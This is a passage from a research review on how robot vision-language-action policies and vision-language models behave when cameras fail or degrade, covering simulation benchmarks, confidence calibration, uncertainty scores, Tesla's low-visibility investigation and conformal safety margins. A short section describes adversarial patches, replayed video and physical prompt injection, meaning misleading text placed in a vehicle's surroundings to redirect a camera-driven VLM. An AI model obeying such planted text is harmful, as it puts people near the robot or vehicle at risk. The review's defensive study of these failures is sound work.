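Suh and colleagues also say that blackout can change the commands immediately. The clearest case is GR00T without joint readings, which scored 0.50 in the first second of a wrist-camera blackout. With joint readings, every policy scored at least 0.94 in that second, so the black image didn't send the arm off course right away.

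### Ten trials each on a real arm

To check the simulation, Suh and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of a small real robot arm, the WidowX, putting a black block in a bowl. They ran ten trials for each condition, with the fault present throughout.

With joint readings, the robot succeeded ten times out of ten with working cameras, nine times with a black scene camera and five times with a frozen one. It failed every trial with a faulty wrist camera, whether black or frozen. The wrist result is convincing, but the gap between nine and five could be chance, since two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about one time in seven. In two of the nine successes with a black scene camera, the arm touched something it shouldn't have, which never happened with working cameras.

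In simulation, freezing drove the joints towards their limits, but this didn't happen consistently on the real arm. The arm's software clipped large commands and kept the joints inside fixed bounds, which may be part of the reason.

### What joint readings can replace

Proprioception carries no information about the bowl, and the test results fit that closely. On the WidowX, removing it reduced successes under scene blackout from nine to zero. In simulation, proprioception raised π0.5's success rate under scene blackout from 9% to 29%, but it turned few failures into successes when the camera was frozen.

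In simulation, Suh and colleagues made chosen items invisible to one camera while leaving them physically in place, which would be hard to do with real hardware. When they hid the whole robot from the scene camera, π0.5 succeeded 51% of the time with joint readings and 13% without. When they hid the objects from the wrist camera, both policies fell below 3%, with or without joint readings, even though the scene camera still showed every object.

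The scene camera had information about the objects, but the policies failed to use it, so a spare sensor doesn't automatically give a robot a backup.

Joint readings can slightly worsen a robot's behavior when a camera fails. With the wrist camera frozen from the start, π0.5 touched other objects in 19.5% of time steps with joint readings and 12.6% without them.

### Two repairs and their price

Suh and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train the policy with one camera's image blacked out in 20% of the training samples. These are success rates (%) for π0.5 with joint readings on one LIBERO suite:

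| Blackouts in training | Scene black | Scene frozen | Wrist black | Wrist frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 2.7 | 20.7 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera | 94.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera | 16.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 30.0 |
| Either camera, 10% each | 85.7 | 12.7 | 68.3 | 8.7 |

Training on black images helps a lot with black images and somewhat with frozen ones. The benefit doesn't transfer from one camera to the other, and training for both cameras loses most of the benefit against freezing. Two training runs of the scene-camera recipe scored 45% and 61% with a frozen scene camera, so a difference of about ten points between policies trained only once is weak evidence that one is better.

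Unintended contact sometimes rose when the policy had no joint readings. With a frozen wrist camera, the wrist-trained policy still failed every episode. It exceeded joint speed limits less often than it did with joint readings, but it touched the wrong objects in 10.0% of time steps, up from 5.9%.

The other remedy needs no retraining. A VLA first converts each image into lists of numbers called embeddings. When the software detected an all-black image or an exact repeat of the previous one, it replaced that camera's embeddings with averages from normal images, so the policy received something like a typical view instead of the faulty one.

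When π0.5 had joint readings and a scene camera frozen from the start, successes rose from 9 to 102 out of 150, and the arm disturbed fewer objects. When the scene camera's image was black, successes rose from 34 to 97, but the arm knocked another object out of place in 20 episodes, up from 10. Suh and colleagues suggest that a black image makes the arm move less, which limits collisions, while the average may act like a valid picture and set the arm moving again without current information.

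The same replacement reduced successes when the wrist camera failed around the moment of the grasp, from 115 to 76 with a black image and from 103 to 71 with a frozen one. A frozen wrist image of a bowl in the gripper stays roughly accurate while the arm carries the bowl, so discarding it may lose useful information. Ideally, the fix would depend on which camera had failed and what the arm was doing at the time.

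### Faults that no camera can see

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, kept every LIBERO task the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up, including camera position, how precisely the arm follows commands, control-loop speed and gripper-pad wear. They tested nine VLAs on eleven such changes at five levels of severity, for a total of 881,500 episodes. Average success across the eight models they ran on every suite fell from 93% to 77% at the middle level and 51% at the harshest.

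At the middle level, moving the scene camera lowered success the most, to 45%. Random noise in the arm's reported position lowered it the least, to 93.1% from 93.2% without noise. However, the effect of joint-sensor noise depends on where it enters the system.

A robot's policy receives joint readings as an input, and its controller uses them to work out how to carry out each command. In the main test only the policy's copy was noisy, so the arm still moved correctly and the policy could see the arm's position through the cameras. Cui and colleagues then added the same noise to the controller's own estimate, using OpenVLA-OFT on one suite with 100 episodes per noise level. Noise of up to 5 mm had no visible effect. Success was 89% at 1 cm and 47% at 2 cm, compared with 96% when only the policy's copy had the 2 cm noise.

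A real fault in a joint sensor would normally corrupt both copies, so the harmless result in the main test is the less realistic one. That result also doesn't hold for every policy. X-VLA, which outputs target positions for the hand instead of small movements, fell from 98% to 78% at the highest noise level.

NORA and MolmoAct also passed the test, but only because they don't use the joint readings. The same may be true of π0.5. Cui and colleagues list joint readings among its inputs, but Suh and colleagues write that the released LIBERO version doesn't use them, and the noise changed its first command no more than its ordinary randomness did.

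The results for proprioception are fairly consistent with each other. Most policies barely depend on the readings when the cameras work, but the readings can partly substitute for a camera that fails.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether training on varied images protects a robot against hardware faults. They compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, the same model with extra training on the LIBERO-Plus changes. When the scene camera was moved, OFT-Plus succeeded 79% of the time and the original 59%. When the camera and arm were miscalibrated, which makes every movement go off at an angle, OFT-Plus scored 66% and the original 67%. The first image of a miscalibrated run is identical to a normal one, so practice with varied images doesn't help. The extra training also didn't help with a shifted wrist camera, which does change the image, because it had varied only the scene camera. Training seems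 to protect mainly against the faults it includes.

The miscalibration hardly affected X-VLA, which scored 97%. X-VLA sends the arm target positions, so each new command can correct the remaining error, whereas errors in small relative movements can add up. This design didn't protect it when the scene camera was moved, and it scored 30%.

Late commands reduced success even more. In a pilot test, a 0.4-second delay in commands reaching the arm cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 97% to 1%. Cui and colleagues left delay out of the final benchmark because a simple change to the surrounding software fixes the problem. The change lets the arm settle before planning again from a new image, which works in LIBERO because nothing moves unless the robot moves it.

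### What a simulator can and can't show

A simulator can run the same job from the same starting position with and without a fault, so it is good for finding out what the fault caused. It can also let an arm hit things at full speed hundreds of times without breaking anything. Running that many tests on real robots would be impractical.

The large episode counts are somewhat misleading because episodes of the same job tend to turn out alike. When Cui and colleagues used the job instead of the episode as the unit of analysis, the 95% interval around one of their averages widened from 0.4 to 4.7 percentage points.

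The simulated faults are also simpler than real ones. A black image is completely black and a freeze lasts until the end of the run, whereas a real connection may drop out for half a second and come back, and a hand over the lens leaves some light at the edges. Real faults can also occur together. Fei and colleagues found that two changes at once hurt OpenVLA-OFT more than their separate effects would predict, so tests of one fault at a time probably understate the harm in a dirty, dim workplace with badly calibrated equipment.

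If the scene camera's image freezes in LIBERO, it leaves out only the changes the robot itself has made, but in a real kitchen it would also leave out a person who had just reached for the same bowl.

Some features of simulation have the opposite effect. A simulated policy with a frozen camera keeps moving until time runs out, whereas an operator or a safety system might stop a real arm after the first bump. On the WidowX, the operator ended some failing trials early.

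The chance that a camera will freeze in a particular kitchen has to come from maintenance records, not a simulator. Cui and colleagues don't claim that even their mildest fault levels match measured wear.

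## Whether a robot's confidence falls when its sensors fail

A robot can cope with a faulty camera if it stops and asks for help whenever the image degrades. For KnowNo to do this, the perception module would have to measure its uncertainty and pass it to the LLM. In a VLA, the uncertainty would have to be measurable inside the network that turns images into motion.

### Calibration error

Confidence scores are well calibrated if answers with a confidence of 0.80 turn out to be right 80% of the time. The usual measure of how far scores fall short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

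ECE = Σ (group size ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a detector labels 100 bowls, once through a clean lens and once through a greasy one, and its confidences don't change:

| Labels | Confidence | Right, clean lens | Right, greasy lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 48 (96%) | 35 (70%) |
| 50 | 0.65 | 30 (60%) | 20 (40%) |

With the clean lens, the gaps are 1 and 5 percentage points, so the ECE is 3 points. With the greasy lens, both gaps are 25 points, so the ECE is 25 points. A planner that acts alone on every label with a confidence of 0.95 would be wrong on 4% of those labels with the clean lens and 30% with the greasy lens, but it would ask for help equally often with both.

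A conformal cut-off can work even when ECE is high, as KnowNo's results with GPT-3.5 showed, but only if confidence relates to correctness as it did in the calibration set. The grease has changed that relationship.

ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the detector gave every label a confidence of 0.78, its ECE on the clean day would be zero, because 78 of the 100 labels are right, but the scores would not help the robot decide which bowls to ask about. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. The detector in the table has an AUROC of about 0.76 with the clean lens and 0.65 with the greasy one.

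### Why a network can be confident about a ruined image

A typical image classifier gives each possible label a score, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If a bowl scores 4 for plastic and 1 for metal, "plastic" gets a probability of 0.95. Only the difference between the scores counts, so a bowl that scores −6 for plastic and −9 for metal also gets 0.95. An image that looks like neither material can therefore still produce a confident answer, and classifiers usually have no label for "too dark to tell".

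During training, the network learns a boundary between plastic and metal examples, and its confidence depends roughly on how far an image lies from that boundary. The boundary extends into regions where there were no training images. Glare or darkness can push an image deep into one of these regions, far from the boundary. The confidence is then high but meaningless, because the network was not trained on similar images.

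This suggests two ways to get a better signal. One is to train several networks and check whether they agree, since their decision boundaries tend to be similar near the training images and different elsewhere. The other is to measure directly how far a new image is from the training images.

### Eighty distortions in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared several ways of computing a classifier's confidence on distorted images. They took classifiers trained on two standard photo collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (a thousand classes), and distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each, making 80 distorted versions.

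These are expected calibration errors (ECEs) in percentage points. "Median" is the middle result across the distortions, and a quarter of the distortions gave results at least as bad as the "harder quarter" figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, harder quarter | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, harder quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
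| Ten networks averaged | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on clean images. Dividing the bowl's scores by 1.5 would lower the confidence from 0.95 to 0.88. The same number applies to every later picture, however dark. Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked well for mild distortions and much less well for strong ones. In a separate test on advertising data, it made the probabilities worse.

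Averaging ten networks worked best on both photo collections, and averaging five gave most of the benefit. With every method, though, confidence became less reliable as the distortion grew. Good calibration on clean images was also a poor guide to calibration on distorted ones, so a robot's confidence may be reliable on a sunny morning but may not be at dusk.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

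Robots increasingly use vision-language models (VLMs), which take a picture and a question and reply in words. A VLM can serve as the perception module or as the planner itself. The two ways to get a confidence from a VLM are to ask it to write a number or to read the probabilities it gave to the pieces of text in its answer. KnowNo's letter probabilities are an example of the second.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three commercial VLMs, GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, to state in writing how confident they were in their answers to questions about 78 pictures. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each picture was shown in its original form and with noise, defocus blur or heavy compression, each at five strengths, and the researchers checked more than 3,700 answers by hand. On the easier questions, every model's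 average confidence exceeded its accuracy at every strength, and calibration error grew with the damage, although only slightly for blur and compression.

In one example, GPT-4 Vision was shown a photo of a sheep with a tag on its ear and asked what was on the sheep. It identified the tag with 95% confidence. When moderate noise was added to the photo, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. A robot that made the same mistake would leave an object off its list with no drop in confidence.

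The models sometimes refused to answer when the picture was very bad, which for a robot would amount to asking for help. Under defocus blur, GPT-4 Vision refused far more often than the others and was also the best calibrated. The question sets were small (36 easy, 29 hard and 13 on counting), so the measured differences between models are only rough estimates.

Commercial vision-language models often don't provide their internal probabilities, so *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) uses two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM, to compare written and internal confidence on the same answers. The test had 100 food photos with four possible answers each, shown clean and with six kinds of damage at three strengths.

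For Qwen2-VL, average written confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Internal confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with one exception:

| Images | Answers right | AUROC, written confidence | AUROC, internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
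| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The clean row contains only one wrong answer, so it deserves little weight. The moderate low-light row has eight, which makes it a fairer comparison, and internal confidence still does clearly better there.

The result for severe low light matters most for a robot. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while written confidence fell by 0.03 and internal confidence by 0.06. SmolVLM also failed in severe low light, with accuracy down from 97% to 42% and an internal AUROC close to chance. If a planner used the written 0.87 directly as its confidence in one of four options, no other option could have more than 0.13, which is below the 0.21 cut-off from the bowl example. The planner would act without asking and be wrong almost four times out of five.

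Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, fitted on clean pictures. The model was right 99% of the time on those, but its written confidence was only about 0.90, so the fitted correction raised it. This helped on clean pictures but increased the calibration error on dark ones from 65 to 76 points. The study has a single author, uses one set of photos with artificial damage, and leaves open whether larger models have the same weakness. But it shows that a confidence signal can be good across most kinds of damage and still fail on the kind that ruins the model's answers.

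### The confidence of a vision-language-action model

Some VLAs choose each movement as a string of discrete symbols, much as an LLM chooses words, so each symbol has a probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged these probabilities to get a confidence score for each moment of a task. They tested four such VLAs on LIBERO's simulated tabletop tasks, running each model 500 times on each task suite.

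For OpenVLA, the vision-language-action model studied in most detail, confidence matched success best around the middle of a job, when the robot had seen more but the outcome was still open. The match got worse again towards the end. One reason is that the network's probability describes its next movement, not the whole job. After the arm has knocked over a wine bottle, the network can still give a high probability to its next movement, even though the job can no longer succeed. The same could happen with a frozen camera, since the network may still clearly prefer one movement for the scene in the old picture.

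Zollo and Zemel averaged the model's confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. Averaging is unlikely to help much with a faulty camera, because all 20 versions would use the same bad image. They did not test sensor faults, and they write that simulation leaves out sensor noise and hardware failures.

Many current VLAs, including π0.5, produce continuous movements and have no symbol probabilities to average. Two groups have instead used the numbers inside the network to measure how familiar the current situation is.

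*VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses random coin flips to estimate how unfamiliar a situation is. Each moment in a set of successful demonstrations gets a random string of +1s and −1s, and a small extra network learns to predict the string from the VLA's internal state. If a situation occurred only once, the network can learn its string exactly. If it occurred 100 times with 100 different strings, the best prediction is their average, which is close to zero. The average squared size of the prediction is 1/*n* for a situation seen *n* times, so a large value means an unfamiliar situation.

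The extra network also receives the current step number, since an open gripper is normal before a grasp but may signal a problem after the lift. In principle, this could reveal a wrist camera that froze during the approach, because its picture would not fit the later steps. A final stage converts familiarity into a probability of success, using runs that people have labelled as successes or failures. Huang and colleagues report better estimates than the alternatives on LIBERO and on two altered versions, including LIBERO-Plus, which has degraded images. Accurate probabilities under a particular camera fault would probably require labelled runs with that fault, including failures.

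Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured distance from the training data more directly. They store the VLA's internal representations of its training observations and score each new observation by how poorly the stored ones cover it. With a single stored observation, the score is almost exactly 1 − *k*², where *k* is the new observation's similarity to the stored one, falling from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are far apart. A similarity of 0.9 gives a score of about 0.19, 0.5 gives about 0.75, and a similarity near 0 gives nearly 1.

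The method needs only one policy, and Keller and colleagues found that it worked about as well as comparing two separately trained policies and was up to 50 times as fast. They can also score each input separately. A score on the camera's representation can flag an unfamiliar picture, and a score on the combined inputs can flag a familiar picture that doesn't match the joint readings. A frozen image creates this mismatch once the arm has moved, although the mismatch would be small in the first second.

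Keller and colleagues also found that a score does well on the standard LIBERO evaluation mainly by distinguishing jobs the training covered well from those it didn't. A camera fault can happen in the middle of a well-covered job, so a good result on that evaluation is weak evidence of how the score responds to faults. When they altered the inputs within a job and handed the least familiar situations to a stronger policy, choosing those situations with one of their scores worked better than choosing them by the disagreement between two policies.

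The stronger policy stood in for a human helper, but it had trained on the same kinds of altered input. That makes it more like a person in the kitchen than a remote operator who sees only the robot's faulty picture. Keller and colleagues also caution that unfamiliar situations do not always lead to failure, so a robot that asked for help in all of them would ask some unnecessary questions.

Failure detectors, which monitor a VLA and raise an alarm, face the same problem when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports that designers usually set the alarm thresholds under the original conditions, and finds that training and calibrating on deliberately altered scenes can make detection more reliable when conditions change. For damaged images, *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) presents a model that estimates how much the risk of failure would drop if one of several kinds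 of damage present at once were removed. The tests covered OpenVLA and π0.5 in simulation and a version of π0.5 on a real arm. The model uses only the current image and the instruction, so it would have no way to detect that an otherwise clear picture had frozen.

### A test that nobody seems to have run

There appears to be no published test of an ask-for-help planner like KnowNo running on a failing camera. The closest is in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026), which describes VIRF, a planner that checks its plans with formal logic. The test put errors into VIRF's description of the scene, such as an object listed as both plastic and metal, or a liquid of unknown type. VIRF switched to asking a question in every case.

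That is the right response, but these errors were easy to detect because the descriptions were contradictory, as with an object listed as both plastic and metal, or explicitly incomplete, as with an unknown liquid. If glare makes a detector label a metal bowl as plastic, the description is consistent and complete, so the logic would not detect the error.

Researchers could test this directly by running the kitchen scenarios with a dirty, dark or frozen camera and counting how often the robot asks a question when its description of the scene is wrong. If it asks no more often than when the description is right, the questions do not protect against the fault.

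### A frozen frame and an empty table

Better-calibrated confidence would solve part of the problem, but some wrong readings contain no sign that anything is wrong. A detector's confidence about what a frozen frame shows is justified, but the frame is out of date, and a single image doesn't record when it was taken. The training images probably included many like it, so averaging several networks or measuring the image's distance from the training data wouldn't help. This is one reason the freezes in the experiments by Suh and colleagues were so harmful.

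A blocked view causes a different problem, because the detector may miss an object entirely. If the robot's own arm fills most of the frame with a plain surface, the counter can look empty, and the detector may list no bowl. Detectors give a confidence only to the objects they list, so a missed bowl gets no score rather than a low one. Passing the detector's confidences to the planner would help when a bowl's material is in doubt, but not when the bowl is missing from the list.

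The meaning of an empty detection list depends on what the camera could see. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a bowl is on the counter, and the detector misses 5% of the bowls in plain view and never reports one that isn't there. If the camera can see the counter and the detector finds no bowl, the chance that one is there drops to about 5%. If the view is blocked, the image gives no information about the bowl and the chance stays at 50%. To tell these cases apart, a planner needs to know which parts of the counter the camera could see, not just that the detector found no bowl.

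### When someone wants the reading to be wrong

Some of the errors caused by dirt and darkness will come with low confidence, and the robot will ask for help. But someone who tampers with the input can search for readings that the network gets wrong with high confidence, and can keep using one that works. Exchangeability also fails, because the attacker chooses the case. A guarantee against an attacker needs a limit on how far the attacker can change the reading.

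*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, reports that a small visual patch reduced the success of vision-language-action models (VLAs) by up to 100% across simulated tasks, and that such patches can also work in physical settings. The survey also covers an evaluation, partly on real robots, in which most attacks caused failures of no particular kind or made the robot stop moving. A robot that stops moving does less harm than one that follows an attacker's plan, but it doesn't ask for help.

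In a VLA, a small error can also grow. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how a disturbed image changes the arm's movement, which changes the camera's view and so affects the next movement. However, an attack in a real room has to work despite changes in angle, distance and light, the robot's own motion, and the camera's automatic exposure. The survey therefore recommends that future studies report whether their attacks work physically, as well as how much they change a network's output.

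Some attacks leave the camera's reading accurate. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested misleading text placed in the surroundings of a ground vehicle that used a camera and a VLM. More than 80% of the attempts succeeded, even with motion blur and changes in distance and lighting. A check on image quality would have found no fault, because the text was there. An attacker can also replay old video, a deliberate version of the frozen frame. *Physical AI* notes that such a stream can appear valid unless the robot can trust its timestamps and source.

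### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The largest public case of a vision system failing to detect that its view is poor involves Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software, which needs a driver who is ready to take over. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation into FSD. It followed four crashes in poor visibility, including one in which a Model Y killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*.

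Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. Its degradation detection function is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust spoils the view and alert the driver, which is the car's equivalent of asking for help. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not detect the impaired view or alert the driver "until immediately before the crash occurred". In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

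A warning just before a crash is of little use to a driver, so it has to be early as well as correct. Tesla changed the function after the pedestrian's death, but Jalopnik reports that the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

The nine cases can't show how often the function fails, because the file covers crashes and would leave out drives on which the alert came in time. NHTSA also suspects that Tesla underreported crashes because of limits in how the company labelled its data. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means that the agency has found enough to suggest that the problem may be real and significant. It isn't a finding that the cars are defective.

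In the latest reported step, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information on July 2, 2026. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the news site Electrek, says that NHTSA wants all material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla began removing the front radar from its cars in 2021. The agency is also looking at a 2024 change that turned FSD's visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. Tesla had until August 12 to reply, and there appears to have been no recall or closure of the case since.

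## Safety margins calibrated on perception errors

KnowNo's guarantee does not cover errors by the perception module. One remedy is to measure how large those errors tend to be and give the planner a safety margin large enough to cover them. This works best for distances. If a chair may be 70 cm from where the software has placed it, the planner can keep the robot 70 cm further away.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) did this in *Perceive With Confidence* for a walking robot that has to cross a room without touching the chairs. Several of them had worked on KnowNo, and they again used conformal prediction, but with a whole room as each calibration case. A longer paper of the same name (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) adds faster robot runs and a second kind of perception module.

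### From 400 rooms to one margin

The robot's camera measures depth, and a pretrained neural network called 3DETR converts each depth image into 3D boxes around objects. The software treats everything inside the 15 likeliest boxes as occupied. In an unfamiliar room a box may come out too small or in the wrong place, so the software moves every side of every box outwards by a margin *q*. The calibration finds a *q* that is large enough:

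1. Build 400 simulated rooms, each 8 m by 8 m with one to five chairs. The simulator supplies the true position of every chair.
2. In each room, run the detector from every position in a fixed set. The longer paper uses 400 positions and the 2024 version 2,000.
3. Find the smallest *q* at which the enlarged boxes cover every visible part of every chair from every one of those positions. This is the room's score.
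4. Sort the scores and take a cut-off, as KnowNo does.

Suppose a chair stands between 2.0 m and 2.6 m along one wall. From the doorway, the detector draws its box from 2.1 m to 2.7 m, so the box has to grow by 0.1 m to cover the chair. From a corner with a poor view, the box runs from 2.5 m to 2.9 m and has to grow by 0.5 m. If no other position requires more growth, the room's score is 0.5 m, even if the detector is nearly perfect everywhere else. If the detector misses the chair, the nearest other box has to grow until it covers the chair, which could mean metres of growth.

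With a tolerated error of 15%, the plain formula picks the 341st smallest of the 400 scores. Dixit and colleagues tightened the setting as Ren and colleagues did, which moves the cut-off to about the 357th score. The resulting margin was 0.75 m on each side of a box, so a chair 0.6 m wide takes up 2.1 m of the map even when its original box was exactly right. Training the detector further on 100 separate rooms before calibration reduced the margin to 0.65 m.

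In a new room of the same kind, there is then at least an 85% chance that the enlarged boxes cover every visible chair from every position in the set. Because this guarantee holds for all the positions together, the risk does not add up from step to step the way it did with wrong descriptions on a long errand.

### Why the worst position counts

A robot doesn't visit positions at random. Its planner chooses a route based on the detector's output, and the route determines what the camera sees next. The robot's own motion therefore causes a distribution shift. A different planner, or the same planner with a different margin, would take the robot to other places and produce other errors. Averaging the detector's errors over positions would take less work, but it wouldn't account for this shift.

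The shift is likely to be harmful. Planners look for gaps between obstacles, and a chair that the detector has missed looks like a gap, so a robot following a planner may encounter its detector's mistakes more often than one wandering about.

Calibrating on the position with the largest error removes the problem, because no route can lead to a position with a larger error than the one used in calibration. This holds only if the planner uses the same set of sampled positions, as it did in these experiments.

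For comparison, Mei and colleagues also calibrated a version on the error averaged over rooms and positions, which gave a margin of only 0.05 m. They then counted the runs in which the software at any moment marked part of a chair as free space. At every tolerated error rate they tried, the share of such runs stayed within the limit for the worst-case version but exceeded it for the averaged version. An average can mislead here because each run includes many views. For example, a detector that misses a chair in 5% of views would miss it at least once in 64% of runs with 20 independent views.

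### From enlarged boxes to a route

The software divides the room into occupied, free and unknown space. At the start, the enlarged boxes fill much of the view. After each new image, the software keeps space marked as occupied only if every image so far has marked it that way, and it adds newly cleared space to the free area. Views from different sides trim the padding, and within a few updates the boxes usually shrink enough to let the robot through.

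The planner only moves the robot through free space. It also rejects any state that would make a collision unavoidable, such as walking too fast to stop before a chair. If the goal isn't yet in free space, the robot heads for a point on the edge of free space and looks again from there. The planner treats space hidden behind a chair as unknown, so the calibration only has to cover errors on objects the camera could see.

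If the boxes cover the chairs, a robot that stays in the free space hits nothing, provided that the software knows the robot's position and nothing else in the room moves.

### Simulated rooms and a real quadruped

In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, with or without the extra detector training, but it reached the goal slightly less often than with the original boxes. The true collision rate is therefore probably below about 3%, although the guarantee allowed 15%. The margin is larger than the robot needed because it also covers positions the robot never visited. In a harder set of 100 rooms, each with a chair directly between the start and the goal, both the averaged version and the uncalibrated detector fell short of 85% safety.

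The large margin caused more trouble when the chairs stood at an angle. The boxes line up with the walls, so they fit a turned chair badly, and the margin rose to 1.10 m. In one room the robot got stuck although there was a way through. Mei and colleagues then replaced the box detector with NU-MCC, a network that estimates the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. The calibration sets a threshold, and the software marks every point with an estimate below it as occupied. The robot reached the goal more often (the paper gives the gain as 40% in one place and 46% in another) and still avoided every collision.

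The real tests used a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, in a room with 30 arrangements of four to eight chairs. With the worst-case version's margin of 0.73 m, the robot stayed safe in 90% of the runs. Some arrangements had passages about 1.8 m wide, and this margin left the robot about 0.4 m of that width. The averaged version, with a margin of 0.02 m, hit a chair in half of the runs and mistook part of a chair for free space in all of them. The reported 93.3% reduction in such mistakes implies that the worst-case version made them in two runs. Since three of its runs were unsafe, at least one collision probably had some other cause.

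Mei and colleagues then raised the average speed from 0.4 to 1.5 m/s and ran 15 new arrangements:

| Calibration | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst position | 20% | 53.3% |
| Average over positions | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The 20% collision rate is above the 15% that the guarantee allows, but only three runs had collisions. A robot with a true collision rate of 15% would collide at least that often in about 40% of such tests.

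The guarantee didn't strictly apply to the real robot, because the calibration rooms and the real rooms weren't exchangeable. The calibration rooms were simulated and had one to five chairs, while the real ones had four to eight. Mei and colleagues used depth images partly because these differ less between simulation and reality. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, suggests another way to handle this gap, robust conformal prediction, which allows for a limited shift between calibration and use. The real results are still encouraging, since the method worked reasonably well outside the conditions its guarantee covers.

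### What a faulty camera would do to the map

None of these tests included a sensor fault. The consequences below are deductions from the published map rule, and nobody appears to have tested them.

The rule keeps space as occupied only if every image marks it as occupied. A single image that misses a chair can erase it from the map, and no later image can put it back. This is harmless while the guarantee holds, because then no image misses a chair. But if a fault spoils the view for half a second, the map can stay wrong for the rest of the run. If the map updated once per second and each update had an independent 1% chance of erasing part of a chair, about a quarter of the slower runs, which took about 28 seconds, would end up with a false gap.

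A rule more tolerant of bad images would clear a patch of space only after three images agreed that it was empty. The guarantee would still hold, because marking more space as occupied never makes the robot more likely to hit a chair, but the robot would wait longer for a path to open. The rule would protect against one or two isolated bad images, but not against a frozen camera, which would supply the same image three times.

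A frozen camera image would also shift the chairs on the software's map. The camera measures the distance to a chair, and the software adds the robot's position to place the chair on the map. If the image freezes with a chair 2 m ahead, the software keeps placing the chair 2 m ahead of the robot as it walks. After the robot has walked 0.73 m, the enlarged box has moved past the front edge of the real chair, assuming the box fitted exactly to begin with, and the software starts to mark the space where the chair stands as free. At 0.4 m/s, that takes less than two seconds. On the Go1, the same camera also helps to estimate the robot's position, so a freeze could corrupt that estimate as well.

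Miscalibration would do less damage. If a knock turns the camera by 5 degrees, a chair 4 m away shifts by about 0.35 m on the map, which uses up about half the margin. Most rooms have that much to spare, except those with scores close to the cut-off.

Designers can include sensor faults in the calibration. Mei and colleagues explain that each calibration room can have its own sensor errors at every position, including errors that grow with distance or are correlated between positions. This works well for lasting faults. If one room in a hundred has a badly mounted camera, the cut-off barely changes.

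Brief, random faults can make the cut-off too large to be useful. If one image in a hundred is useless, about 98% of the calibration rooms will have a useless image from at least one of their 400 positions. If that image hides a chair, the room's score becomes huge. The cut-off would then be so large that the map showed no free space. The worst-case score protects against the shift caused by the robot's own motion, but it also lets one bad image determine a whole room's score. Dixit and colleagues add that errors that change over time are harder to include than errors tied to a position.

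### When the robot's own state is uncertain

The uncertain quantity in a drone, car or balancing machine is often its own position, speed or tilt, which engineers call its state. The software estimates the state from sensor readings, and the estimate can be wrong.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the error in the state estimate over a whole run. In the calibration runs, a reference system records the true state, so the software can compute the estimate's error at each sampling time. Each complete run counts as one case, and the cut-off over many runs gives a radius. In a new run, the error stays within that radius at every sampling time with the chosen probability. This holds even if errors within a run depend on each other.

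The method needs the true states during calibration, for example from a motion-capture system such as the one Mei and colleagues used to record chair positions. The bound is an average over exchangeable runs, so it gives no guarantee for any particular state. If the new radius makes the controller drive differently than it did in the calibration runs, the robot's own motion again shifts the distribution of states. *Perceive With Confidence* avoids this shift by scoring the worst position.

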